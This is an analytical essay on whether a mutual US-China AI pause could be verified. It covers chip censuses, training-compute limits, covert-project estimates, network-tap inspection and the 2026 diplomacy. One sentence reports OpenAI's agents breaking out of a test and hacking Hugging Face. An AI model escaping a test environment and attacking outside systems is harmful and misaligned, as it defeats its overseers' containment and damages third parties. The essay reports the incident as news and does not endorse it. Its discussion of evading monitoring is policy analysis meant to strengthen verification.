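One reader commented with a real example of the pattern, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Its author wrote that stopping AI development was neither realistic nor desirable, especially when "our adversaries will not slow down". The reader took this to mean that the author had assumed, without discussion, that a mutual pause was impossible. That may be right, but an author who had considered a treaty and given up on it could have written the same sentence.

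A writer who mentions an agreement, an offer or inspections is probably thinking about a mutual pause, while one who writes only about what happens "while we pause" probably means a unilateral one. But many articles have only one sentence about China, and it doesn't show which kind of pause the writer has in mind. Someone who is already annoyed, as Alexander said he was, will tend to read those articles as attacks on a unilateral pause.

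### Testing the 80%

Nobody seems to have counted systematically how opponents of a pause use China in their arguments, and Alexander's figure was only an impression. Elsewhere in the thread, a reader asked him for an example of such a debate, and someone, apparently Alexander, replied with six links. The person replying said that some of the debates had taken place in person, and admitted to having seen only the headline and subtitle of one of the articles. Another link was just a search on X for posts about China and pausing AI.

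The list did not convince the reader. The three items the reader could examine all raised China, but each also made at least one other argument, such as the economic cost of a pause or the possibility of working on safety while development continued. The reader counted two of the six items as pure examples of the Opponent, but had been unable to open one and had declined to search through the other. The reader concluded that people like the Opponent did exist, but that nothing on the list justified 80%.

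Another reader suggested a post by Senator John Fetterman as an example. Someone replied that Fetterman was attacking a proposed moratorium on data centers, presumably the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, which really would be unilateral. Fetterman had described his target correctly, so his post isn't evidence of the pattern.

A slightly larger set is possible. Readers in the thread described five published pieces in enough detail to sort, at least roughly:

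- the Heritage commentary
- an article by James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank
- a Fox News report on a Senate hearing, whose headline warned that a pause would cede power to China
- an argument by Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, which one reader said relied on China
- an argument by Dean W. Ball, who writes about AI policy, which the same reader said did not

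Three more come from elsewhere: Andreessen's 2023 essay, the objection by Michael Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce, and a contribution to the Effective Altruism Forum's 2023 debate. The forum contributor told a supporter that a pause was very unlikely to get enough international backing, so governments would either pause with too small a coalition or give up the idea.

| Kind of objection | Who made it |
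|---|---|
| Treats the pause as one that China would not join | Pethokoukis; Fox News |
| Could mean that, or that China would refuse a deal | Heritage; Hoffman |
| Says that other countries would refuse or ignore a pause | Richards; the forum contributor |
| Mentions China, but objects mainly on other grounds | Andreessen |
| Makes no argument about China | Ball |

Two of the eight (25%) follow the pattern, or four (50%) if both ambiguous ones do. If the true figure were 80% and these were a random sample, the chance of four or fewer would be about 6%, and the chance of two or fewer about 1 in 800. But the sample is far from random, because readers chose most of the eight to win an argument, and the classification of several depends on a reader's one-line description. The eight are some evidence that 80% is too high, but they are not enough to estimate the real figure reliably.

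How many of the eight articles follow the pattern also depends on the standard. The Opponent only repeats that America mustn't stop alone, and none of the articles clearly does the same. Pethokoukis gave two other arguments, and the Fox News report covered regulation as an alternative to a pause. Alexander would presumably use a looser standard and count any article that raises China without mentioning that China would have to stop too. That is reasonable, since an author can misdescribe a proposal in one paragraph and argue well in the next, but an author who meets only the looser standard is much less ridiculous than the Opponent.

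Arguments published since the essay are just as mixed. Christian Catalini asked why China would wait, which is similar to what the essay's Opponent says, but Nicholas Decker and Dario Amodei argued against a pause without suggesting that every advocate wants America to stop alone.

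## Whether the United States and China could detect cheating

Alexander's Supporter says of data center monitoring that "actually the math mostly works out", but Alexander doesn't include the math. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published some in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a US-China deal called Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

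Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* is the clearest short account of the deal, but he isn't neutral. He wrote parts of the scenario and had recently recommended grants to organisations building the monitoring technology.

### Plan A and its census of chips

The AI Futures Project assumed that neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat as hard as they can. The deal has three steps.

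The first is control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia in America and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them, including those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in America and SMIC in China. The two governments would order these companies to ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories.

The second step is a census of existing chips. Most are in data centers that are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Auditors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the team expects to find 98.5% of all chips this way.

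The last step is to move the chips into licensed data centers, called "whitesites", where the other country's auditors can install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them. In a later post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander lists further rules. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train models would have to publish the size of their training runs and prove that they are running the code they claim. Eventually, software in the chips would let either government stop the chips at any time. Cruder off switches would be used until that software is ready.

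The 98.5% depends on how many chips China could hide. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects, which assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both governments are competent. The team was 80% confident that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without America finding "unambiguous evidence of violation". The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of that range, so Alexander seems to have chosen a pessimistic figure.

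But he also wrote that America could be confident of having at least 98.5% of *China's* chips under audit. That doesn't follow, because the supplement's percentages are shares of the world's compute. In November 2025, Alexander estimated that America had ten times as much compute as China. If we ignore other countries, China would then have about 9% of the total, and hiding 1.4% of the world's compute would mean hiding about 15% of China's own. The number of hidden chips is the same, but auditing 85% of China's chips sounds much less reassuring than auditing 98.5%.

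The team's median estimate of that number was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of compute. Counting cooling and the rest of the server, each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, so 1.5 million would draw about 2 gigawatts, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Newer chips would need less power for the same amount of compute. A satellite could probably spot a single site drawing that much power, but the total would be only about 0.2% of China's electricity use, so it wouldn't show up in national statistics if China spread the chips across many sites.

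Smuggling tests how well anyone can keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Using Alexander's ten-to-one ratio, it would be about 3% of the world's compute, twice the share that Plan A allows for. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* described its title question as still unanswered.

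Many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers that China would declare under a deal, and they were smuggled when China had made no promise to prevent it. A worldwide census would also show that chips were missing from the places where Nvidia had officially sold them, even if it didn't show where they had gone. For chips that Huawei designs and SMIC makes, though, the only records of past sales are Chinese. Auditors in the factories could count new chips, but they would have to trust China's count of many older ones or use spies to check it.

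### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limits

Under Plan A, companies would keep training better models, up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is closer to the pause in Alexander's dialogue. It limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that anyone may use to train a model. It forbids training with more than 10^24 FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for training with between 10^22 and 10^24, and requires neither for smaller runs.

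Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some universities and small companies but not people with gaming computers. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in training. If about half of that capacity is wasted, the limits translate into time as follows.

| Training compute | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
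|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 2 weeks | Up to 6 hours |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | 2 weeks to 4 years | 6 hours to 23 days |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden | Over 4 years | Over 23 days |

A group with 16 chips could therefore break the monitoring rule in two weeks but would need four years to train a forbidden model. A group with a thousand chips could train one in less than a month, so the draft depends heavily on finding large collections of chips. Intelligence and police agencies would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, tips from whistleblowers and "challenge inspections", in which one side demands to see a suspicious site.

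These limits would have made it illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limits low on purpose because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability.

Plan A's hidden stash of 1.5 million H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about 22 minutes. The draft's inspectors therefore couldn't enforce the limit against a determined government, though they could keep such a government well short of the frontier. This is a limited problem for the draft, because a secret copy of DeepSeek-R1 would hardly threaten the world, and a treaty signed soon would leave far fewer chips to hide than there will be in 2029, when *AI 2040* has its deal begin.

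The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimated that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch. Inspectors would interview them and check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

### What a hidden 1.5% could do

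Suppose a training run would take one month on all the world's AI chips. With 1.5% of those chips and the same training methods, a cheater would need about 67 months, or more than five and a half years.

This simple calculation makes cheating look harder than it would be, because no company trains a model on all the world's chips. If the leading company had used 5% of them for a month, a cheater with 1.5% could do the same amount of computation in a little over three months. A member of the Plan A team gave a more useful comparison in the comments on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*. He or she estimated that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, so it would need about two and a half years to do what they could do in a month.

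Better methods would shorten all these times. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year, and another that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone reduced it 7.2-fold. The table applies each estimate to the hidden 1.5%. The middle column assumes that the cheat can use improvements as soon as they appear.

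| Size of the original one-month run | Methods stay fixed | Methods improve threefold a year | One 7.2-fold leap at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the world's chips | 5 years 7 months | 1 year 9 months | 9 months |
| 30 times the hidden chips | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 2 months | 4 months |
| 5% of the world's chips | Just over 3 months | Just under 3 months | 2 weeks |

As the table shows, steady research progress would cut the time a cheat needs from five and a half years to less than two. That is why both plans try to control research as well as chips.

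Plan A estimates that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is a harder task than completing one training run. The project would have to get from today's AI to systems that can do AI research themselves, and then to superintelligence. That takes years of experiments, which also need chips. Plan A models this process with compute as one of the main drivers of progress. In the scenario where China cheats, its secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million. The project is slow partly because it has only 0.25% of the world's compute, well below Alexander's 1.5%.

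The team member who gave the 30-fold figure also estimated about a 10% chance that a covert project would build AI better than top human experts by 2040 without being caught. The same person gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly weakening by then, so by these estimates a secret project is not the most likely way for Plan A to fail. If cheating succeeds only one time in ten, the deal easily meets the detection standard in the earlier game theory example, where even the most demanding ordinary case required inspectors to stop 80% of attempts.

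The 10% is a best guess from a complicated model. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group says it has "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and that its members had different intuitions. The estimate also depends on the deal starting early enough, which in the scenario is about a year before AI can fully automate coding. If governments waited until AI was already speeding up its own development, a covert project could start with much better models and would have less left to do.

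A cheater could also save time by stealing a finished model or starting from one a company had published. They could secretly use legal AI systems to help with their research, though the team expects monitoring of inference to make that very hard. They could also obtain more chips. For example, someone hiding 1.5% of the world's compute in 2029 might try to keep adding to it from a factory with careless auditors.

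But the existing chips would wear out. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that they mostly seem to break after about five years of use. If that is right, a covert 67-month project would outlast its chips and never finish unless it could get replacements. Inspecting chip factories may therefore be more important than hunting for old chips, at least if the agreement lasts.

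### Phones, scattered clusters and better algorithms

A government that couldn't hide specialised chips might try to use ordinary ones instead. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander thinks the Chinese government might barely manage to enlist that many but couldn't do it secretly. Small chips also have too little memory and communicate too slowly to replace a specialised chip like the H100 efficiently.

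This is convincing for now. But if methods keep improving threefold a year, after three years the same model would need only a twenty-seventh as many devices, or 0.2 to 0.4% of today's total. A large country might hide that behind a popular app. The number of devices will grow too. Alexander expects the total power of consumer hardware to double by the mid-2030s at current rates, and says the team would respond around then by taxing production or redesigning consumer chips so they can't train AI.

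Scattering specialised chips is more practical. In *Import AI 398*, Clark (2025) described Streaming DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method that trains a model across separate clusters with about a hundred times less communication between them than earlier methods needed. He pointed out that much of AI policy assumes governments can control AI by watching large data centers, and that distributed training breaks this assumption.

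Scattering a project across smaller sites defeats an inspector who only looks for huge buildings, but the project still needs at least as many chips as a concentrated one, so a good chip census would still show that they were missing. The largest successful decentralised run that Alexander knew of had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used proper AI chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit on unmonitored clusters looks weaker. Sixteen H100s can do about 2.5 × 10^23 operations in a year. Four such clusters, bought for about $2 million in total and linked over the internet without much loss of efficiency, could reach the forbidden 10^24 in a year while each stayed within the size limit. That training run would still be smaller than DeepSeek-R1's, but to prevent it, inspectors would have to track who buys small batches of chips as well as look for large ones.

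Secret state projects are the hardest case because a government can forge records and keep its own police away. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably didn't exist yet, and argued for signing an agreement early because governments might start building them. A 2 gigawatt project would need builders, electricians, engineers and some of the country's best AI researchers, and foreign spies might notice if those researchers disappeared from public life. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering a covert project, but the reader was imagining a world that had already destroyed its chip factories, where a working AI project would stand out more.

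That reader wanted to dismantle the supply chain because chips and factories, unlike ideas, are physical objects. The reader argued that regulators are slow and could never reduce the speed of algorithmic progress by more than half. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, which would make their work easier to monitor but would also give a covert project access to every discovery. The team hopes that companies will race less for discoveries they can't keep to themselves, and wants most progress to come from adding chips, which auditors can count. According to another reader, a member of the team conceded on a podcast that publication wouldn't be enough and that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

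Scher and colleagues would rather ban the research. A ban would deprive a cheater of published discoveries, but inspectors would have to detect work that may need only a few people and a whiteboard. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a laboratory with hundreds of staff, but would be much less likely to expose three mathematicians who had agreed to keep their work secret.

The worst possibility for either plan is a new kind of AI that needs very little compute. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not be robust to one. A member of the Plan A team replied to a similar worry that people had long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that inventing one is hard. That is decent evidence about human researchers but weaker evidence about the next decade, when AI systems may do much of the inventing. If they succeed, counting chips will not help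 detect cheating.

### Telling training from inference

Because both plans allow inference, inspectors who had found the chips would still have to check that nobody was training on them. Companies already use tools for this, but the tools require trusting the chip's maker. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes two. Platform attestation checks that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product with the latest security updates, and confidential computing lets outsiders check which program is running in a sealed part of the chip. An American company might trust Nvidia, but the Chinese government would worry that Nvidia had built in a back door, and the American government would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

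Researchers have therefore designed a system that doesn't require the two countries to trust each other's chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how it would work:

1. The data center's operator declares what its chips are doing.
2. Devices called network taps copy the data passing through the cables and record a fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data.
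3. The operator stores the data itself, so the inspectors don't see its customers' messages or its models.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some of the fingerprints at random and demand the matching data.
5. The operator puts that data into a sealed facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the results agree. The inspectors receive only a report in a format that both sides have approved.

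If the operator had declared inference but was training a model, the repeated computation would give the wrong answer. The operator couldn't make up innocent-looking data afterwards because it wouldn't match the fingerprint.

The math does work out well here. Suppose a fraction f of the data center's work is secret training, and the inspectors check n random samples. The chance that they catch at least one false declaration is:

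1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of a data center's work is secret, inspectors who check 100 samples have a 63% chance of catching it, and those who check 300 have a 95% chance. If only 0.1% is secret, they need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance. These numbers are the same whether the data center does a million computations a day or a trillion, so checking a very large one needn't be much more expensive than checking a small one.

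The formula depends on the taps missing nothing, and much of the remaining engineering is meant to ensure this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire between a cluster and the outside world. It also specifies a gateway that would remove hidden messages from the traffic, so that an operator couldn't smuggle out a secretly trained model by, for example, varying the timing of ordinary replies.

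Tapping the connections inside a data center is harder because they carry far more data. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya recommended sampling that traffic at random instead of recording all of it. He estimated that the taps would add 0.2 to 1.5% to the cost of a data center, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion one. The underlying technology is already on sale, but he listed unsolved questions about optical signal strength, security and fitting the parts together.

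The components exist, but nobody has yet shown that a complete system works in a large commercial data center while a skilled government tries to fool it. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reported that researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum version and were still finishing the papers that describe it. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that a new consortium build a "fully verifiable data center" and that government agencies fund research on the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by researchers at Oxford, found that governments could "eventually" rely on six largely independent methods, including security features in chips and separate devices attached to them, so that one method might catch a cheat who got past another.

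Plan A's estimate that the technology will be ready in one to two years therefore seems possible but optimistic. Engineers might well have taps working in a test data center by then, but securing them against Chinese or American intelligence and installing them in every large data center in both countries would probably take longer.

The simple pause that the Supporter describes would be easier to police than Plan A and would need less of this technology. Under Plan A, companies continue to train models, so inspectors have to check that each training run follows the rules. If all large training runs were illegal, inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were running approved, finished models. In the discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant said it probably makes sense to start by verifying inference, and to audit models after training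 until somebody can verify the training itself.

Some cruder methods are available now. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists several that a country can use without anyone's permission, such as looking for unauthorized data centers by their appearance and heat, monitoring electricity use, studying customs records and rewarding whistleblowers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as one tool among several, which is useful because companies don't publish everything about their data centers. America has also begun to track who ends up with its chips. According to Alexander, the Trump administration introduced rules in January 2026 that require chipmakers to check their customers' identities, as banks do, and to show that those customers check their own customers.

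None of these methods can show what a chip is computing. Until the taps are ready, inspectors would have to stay in the data centers with continuous access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues propose starting this way.

### Compared with nuclear inspections

The Supporter also says that monitoring data centers would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been, which depends on the nuclear agreement.

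Plan A seems more intrusive than New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. New START allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year, while Plan A would put foreign auditors or their devices in every large data center and chip factory year-round. American data centers may be less sensitive than missile bases, but they hold companies' most valuable secrets and customers' private messages, and some do work for the military or intelligence agencies.

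Other agreements offer closer precedents. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Both checked what came out of the gates, and auditors in a chip factory would do much the same job. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors continuously monitored uranium enrichment and tracked centrifuge parts, much as Plan A would track chips. Network taps with a sealed evaluation facility might be less intrusive than the monitoring in Iran if they worked, since inspectors would see only an agreed report.

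The research restrictions in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft go further than any treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither country let the other routinely question its scientists about what they were studying. Iraq had to accept such interviews in the 1990s after losing the Gulf War.

Iraq also shows the risk of inspecting only declared sites. During the 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but failed to discover its secret weapons programme. The agency learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War in 1991, and later asked countries for broader rights to visit undeclared sites. An AI agreement that covered only the whitesites would have the same weakness, so the census and the challenge inspections matter as much as the monitoring devices.

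In some ways, AI should be easier to monitor than nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and one person could carry that much. A serious covert AI project would need hundreds of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find with a cotton swab years later, and nuclear tests shake the ground. A training run leaves nothing comparable, and a thief can copy the finished model onto a few hard drives.

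America and China also have less experience than America and Russia in checking each other's compliance with arms treaties. China lets international inspectors visit some civilian nuclear sites, but it has never signed a treaty that limits its nuclear arsenal and lets a rival inspect it. The Supporter's comparison is based mostly on what Moscow and Washington accepted.

AI inspectors would have less time to act than nuclear inspectors if a country openly broke the agreement and expelled them. The negotiators of the Iran deal wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb after breaking the deal. A country that expelled AI inspectors would already have data centers full of working chips and could begin a large training run within days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more, but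 they decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI. Plan A would address the danger with the software that lets either government shut the chips down remotely, though Alexander admits it might not be ready in time.

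## Whether the two governments would agree

Inspectors can catch cheating only if both governments let them in. By early December 2026, neither had publicly asked the other to pause. They had agreed to hold regular talks about AI, warn each other of serious incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions, but none of these commitments limits how anyone trains a model.

Alexander's Supporter expected China to be more receptive than that, because discussions with Chinese scientists had gone fairly well, Xi Jinping had expressed more concern than Washington, and China was losing the race.

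### What the scientists signed

The Supporter probably means the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings that began in Britain in October 2023. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of computing's highest prize, signed a statement in Beijing saying that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do these things.

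These are close to the red lines that the Supporter wants the two countries to agree on. But the scientists signed as individuals, and crossing one of their lines doesn't oblige any government to act.

Other unofficial meetings have gone less smoothly. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in some of them, says the two sides meant different things by "AI safety". The Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks, and one idea from their side was to put a kill switch in both countries' frontier systems. The Chinese were more interested in American chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. Some Chinese participants asked why the United States kept presenting itself as the leader on safety when it had no basic federal law on AI.

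The Supporter's claim is fair if "pretty successful" means that some eminent scientists agree about the dangers. Their agreement is weak evidence about what their governments would sign.

### What Xi has said

Xi had spoken about AI risk before Alexander wrote the essay. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for systems for early warning and emergency response. At the same session he called for China to become self-reliant in AI.

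He has since been more explicit. In July 2026, at the launch of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, he said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", according to the Center for American Progress. He said much the same beside Trump at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November.

Trump has said nearly the opposite. Hours before Xi spoke at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported both remarks and noted that two days earlier Trump had told the United Nations that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

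So the Supporter is right about what the two presidents have said, but their governments' actions are harder to rank. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and it now runs what the Center for American Progress calls a secret licensing system for frontier models. China published the third version of its AI safety framework in September. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) points to Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his own company's.

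Xi has not asked anyone to slow down. "Human control" is also vague, and Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that there are many Chinese definitions of losing control. A government could sincerely believe in human control and still think its own companies can build superintelligence without losing control of it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to lift export controls. A few months later the United States gathered other countries' AI safety institutes in San Francisco and didn't invite China. Presidents Biden and Xi did agree that November that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

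Trump's administration showed little interest in such talks until the spring of 2026. Geopolitechs attributes much of the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find weaknesses in software and quickly work out how to exploit them. On 24 April a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing. At the summit in May, the two presidents agreed to launch talks between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

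In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late August, China's state broadcaster published what many observers took to be Beijing's two conditions for the talks. The United States had to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and it had to prove that any rules would bind its own companies equally. The Center for American Progress thought the United States had already mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. The center also mentioned a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This proposal is the closest China has come to suggesting a pause, but it is still very far from one.

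The talks went ahead in September despite a report that they wouldn't. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported. China's version of the announcement uses the term "AI", and the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue only because Trump dislikes that term and uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

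Before the talks, the Center for American Progress recommended five outcomes, including a shared definition of the threats that would justify slowing down and a working group on how to slow down. Only one of the five, an emergency line, clearly appears in what the governments announced.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement about nuclear weapons. Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump spoke at the same summit against global rules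 that might constrain AI.

The Supporter hoped that a warning shot would make both governments more willing to make a deal, and the events of 2026 offer some support for this. Mythos seems to have led them to start talks within weeks, and they had a hotline within about two months of the Hugging Face attack. It would presumably take something much worse to get them to stop training.

### How Beijing answered the calls to slow down

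On 14 September, two days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about his essay. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

That reply may not be a refusal, although it sounds like one, because a Chinese official could favour a mutual pause and still be angry about Amodei's essay. Besides asking for a slowdown, Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, pointed out that Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on its use of data centers abroad.

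Guo gave a calmer answer the next day, which 观察者网 printed in full in *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026). He said that as AI advanced faster, governments had to judge more precisely how much to regulate it and be quicker to improve their measures against losing control of it. He also said that a few countries or companies couldn't produce an effective solution by themselves, and that the United Nations should be the main channel.

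In December, Amodei made a statement much closer to the Supporter's proposal. He said that if there were a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", "then yes, we should do it". He thought the chances were very low but that people should try. Asked about this on 8 December, another spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that governments must accurately gauge the level of regulation and promptly improve measures against AI getting out of control, and she called for "genuine multilateralism" (The News International, *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China*, 2026).

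Her answer is almost word for word the one Guo gave in September, although the proposal had changed from a slowdown designed to keep China behind to a pause that would include it. The ministry neither accepted a pause nor ruled one out. China hasn't had to answer a formal offer, so Bessent's claim that the Chinese won't pause is still a guess, though it may be a good one.

The preference for the United Nations could be a problem for a bilateral deal. Geopolitechs explains that China wants to speak for developing countries, and that some Chinese analysts worry an exclusive arrangement with America would undermine that role. A deal that began with two countries and quickly admitted others might suit Beijing better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wants Plan A to work this way. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he said the plan would eventually include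 every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain.

### Whether the side that is behind wants to pause

The Supporter assumes that a country losing a race would like to call it off. This is sensible if China thinks it is losing, but China may not think so. Estimates that Geopolitechs collected in May put Chinese models about six to twelve months behind. On one software engineering test, the best American model scored 79.2% and the best Chinese one 78.8%. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed that Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Someone who believes that will see an American offer to pause as a reason to keep going.

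The terms of a pause also matter. A ban on training anything better than today's best model would let Chinese companies catch up with American ones. But if every company had to stop where it was, or if America kept its chip controls throughout, the pause would preserve the American lead.

It may be hard to satisfy both sides, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 10, losing it is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −10 to everyone. A pause that lets China catch up is worth 6 to each country, while a pause that freezes the American lead is worth 8 to America and 3 to China. Each country is optimistic. America thinks it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no disaster, and China thinks it has a 50% chance.

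| | Racing, with a 5% risk of disaster | Racing, with a 15% risk of disaster | Pause that freezes the lead | Pause that lets China catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **America** | 7.1 | 5.3 | 8 | 6 |
| **China** | 4.25 | 2.75 | 3 | 6 |

At a 5% risk, America would accept only a pause that freezes its lead and China would accept only one that lets it catch up, so they would not reach a deal. At 15%, both countries prefer either pause to racing and only have to negotiate which one. Persuading both governments that the danger is real may therefore do more to bring about a pause than persuading China that it is losing.

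A reader of Astral Codex Ten also argued that if alignment is the reason to pause, China should want a pause even if it were winning, because its own models could escape control too. The Center for American Progress suggested a motive that has little to do with the race. The Communist Party mainly wants to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks it has its own companies under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model.

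That would give Beijing a strong reason to want American companies to slow down, but much less reason to slow down its own. The broadcaster's demand that America first regulate its own companies is consistent with this reading.

Another reader thought China was more interested in a pause now than it would be in two years, because it is still behind in chips and chipmaking. Others replied that China could spend the pause catching up and then cheat. Kokotajlo's answer is to make the deal reversible, so that if it broke down, the countries would destroy the data centers they had built since signing. That would roughly restore the old balance of chips, but Chinese engineers would keep what they had learned about making them. Either government would probably also be reluctant to destroy several hundred billion dollars' worth of computers in the middle of a crisis.

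### The chip controls

America already has a way to slow China down without an agreement. Bessent said the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia under licence is the H200, which he called second-tier. He said the companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build up their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

Chinese companies had been getting around the controls by renting better chips in other countries. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met.

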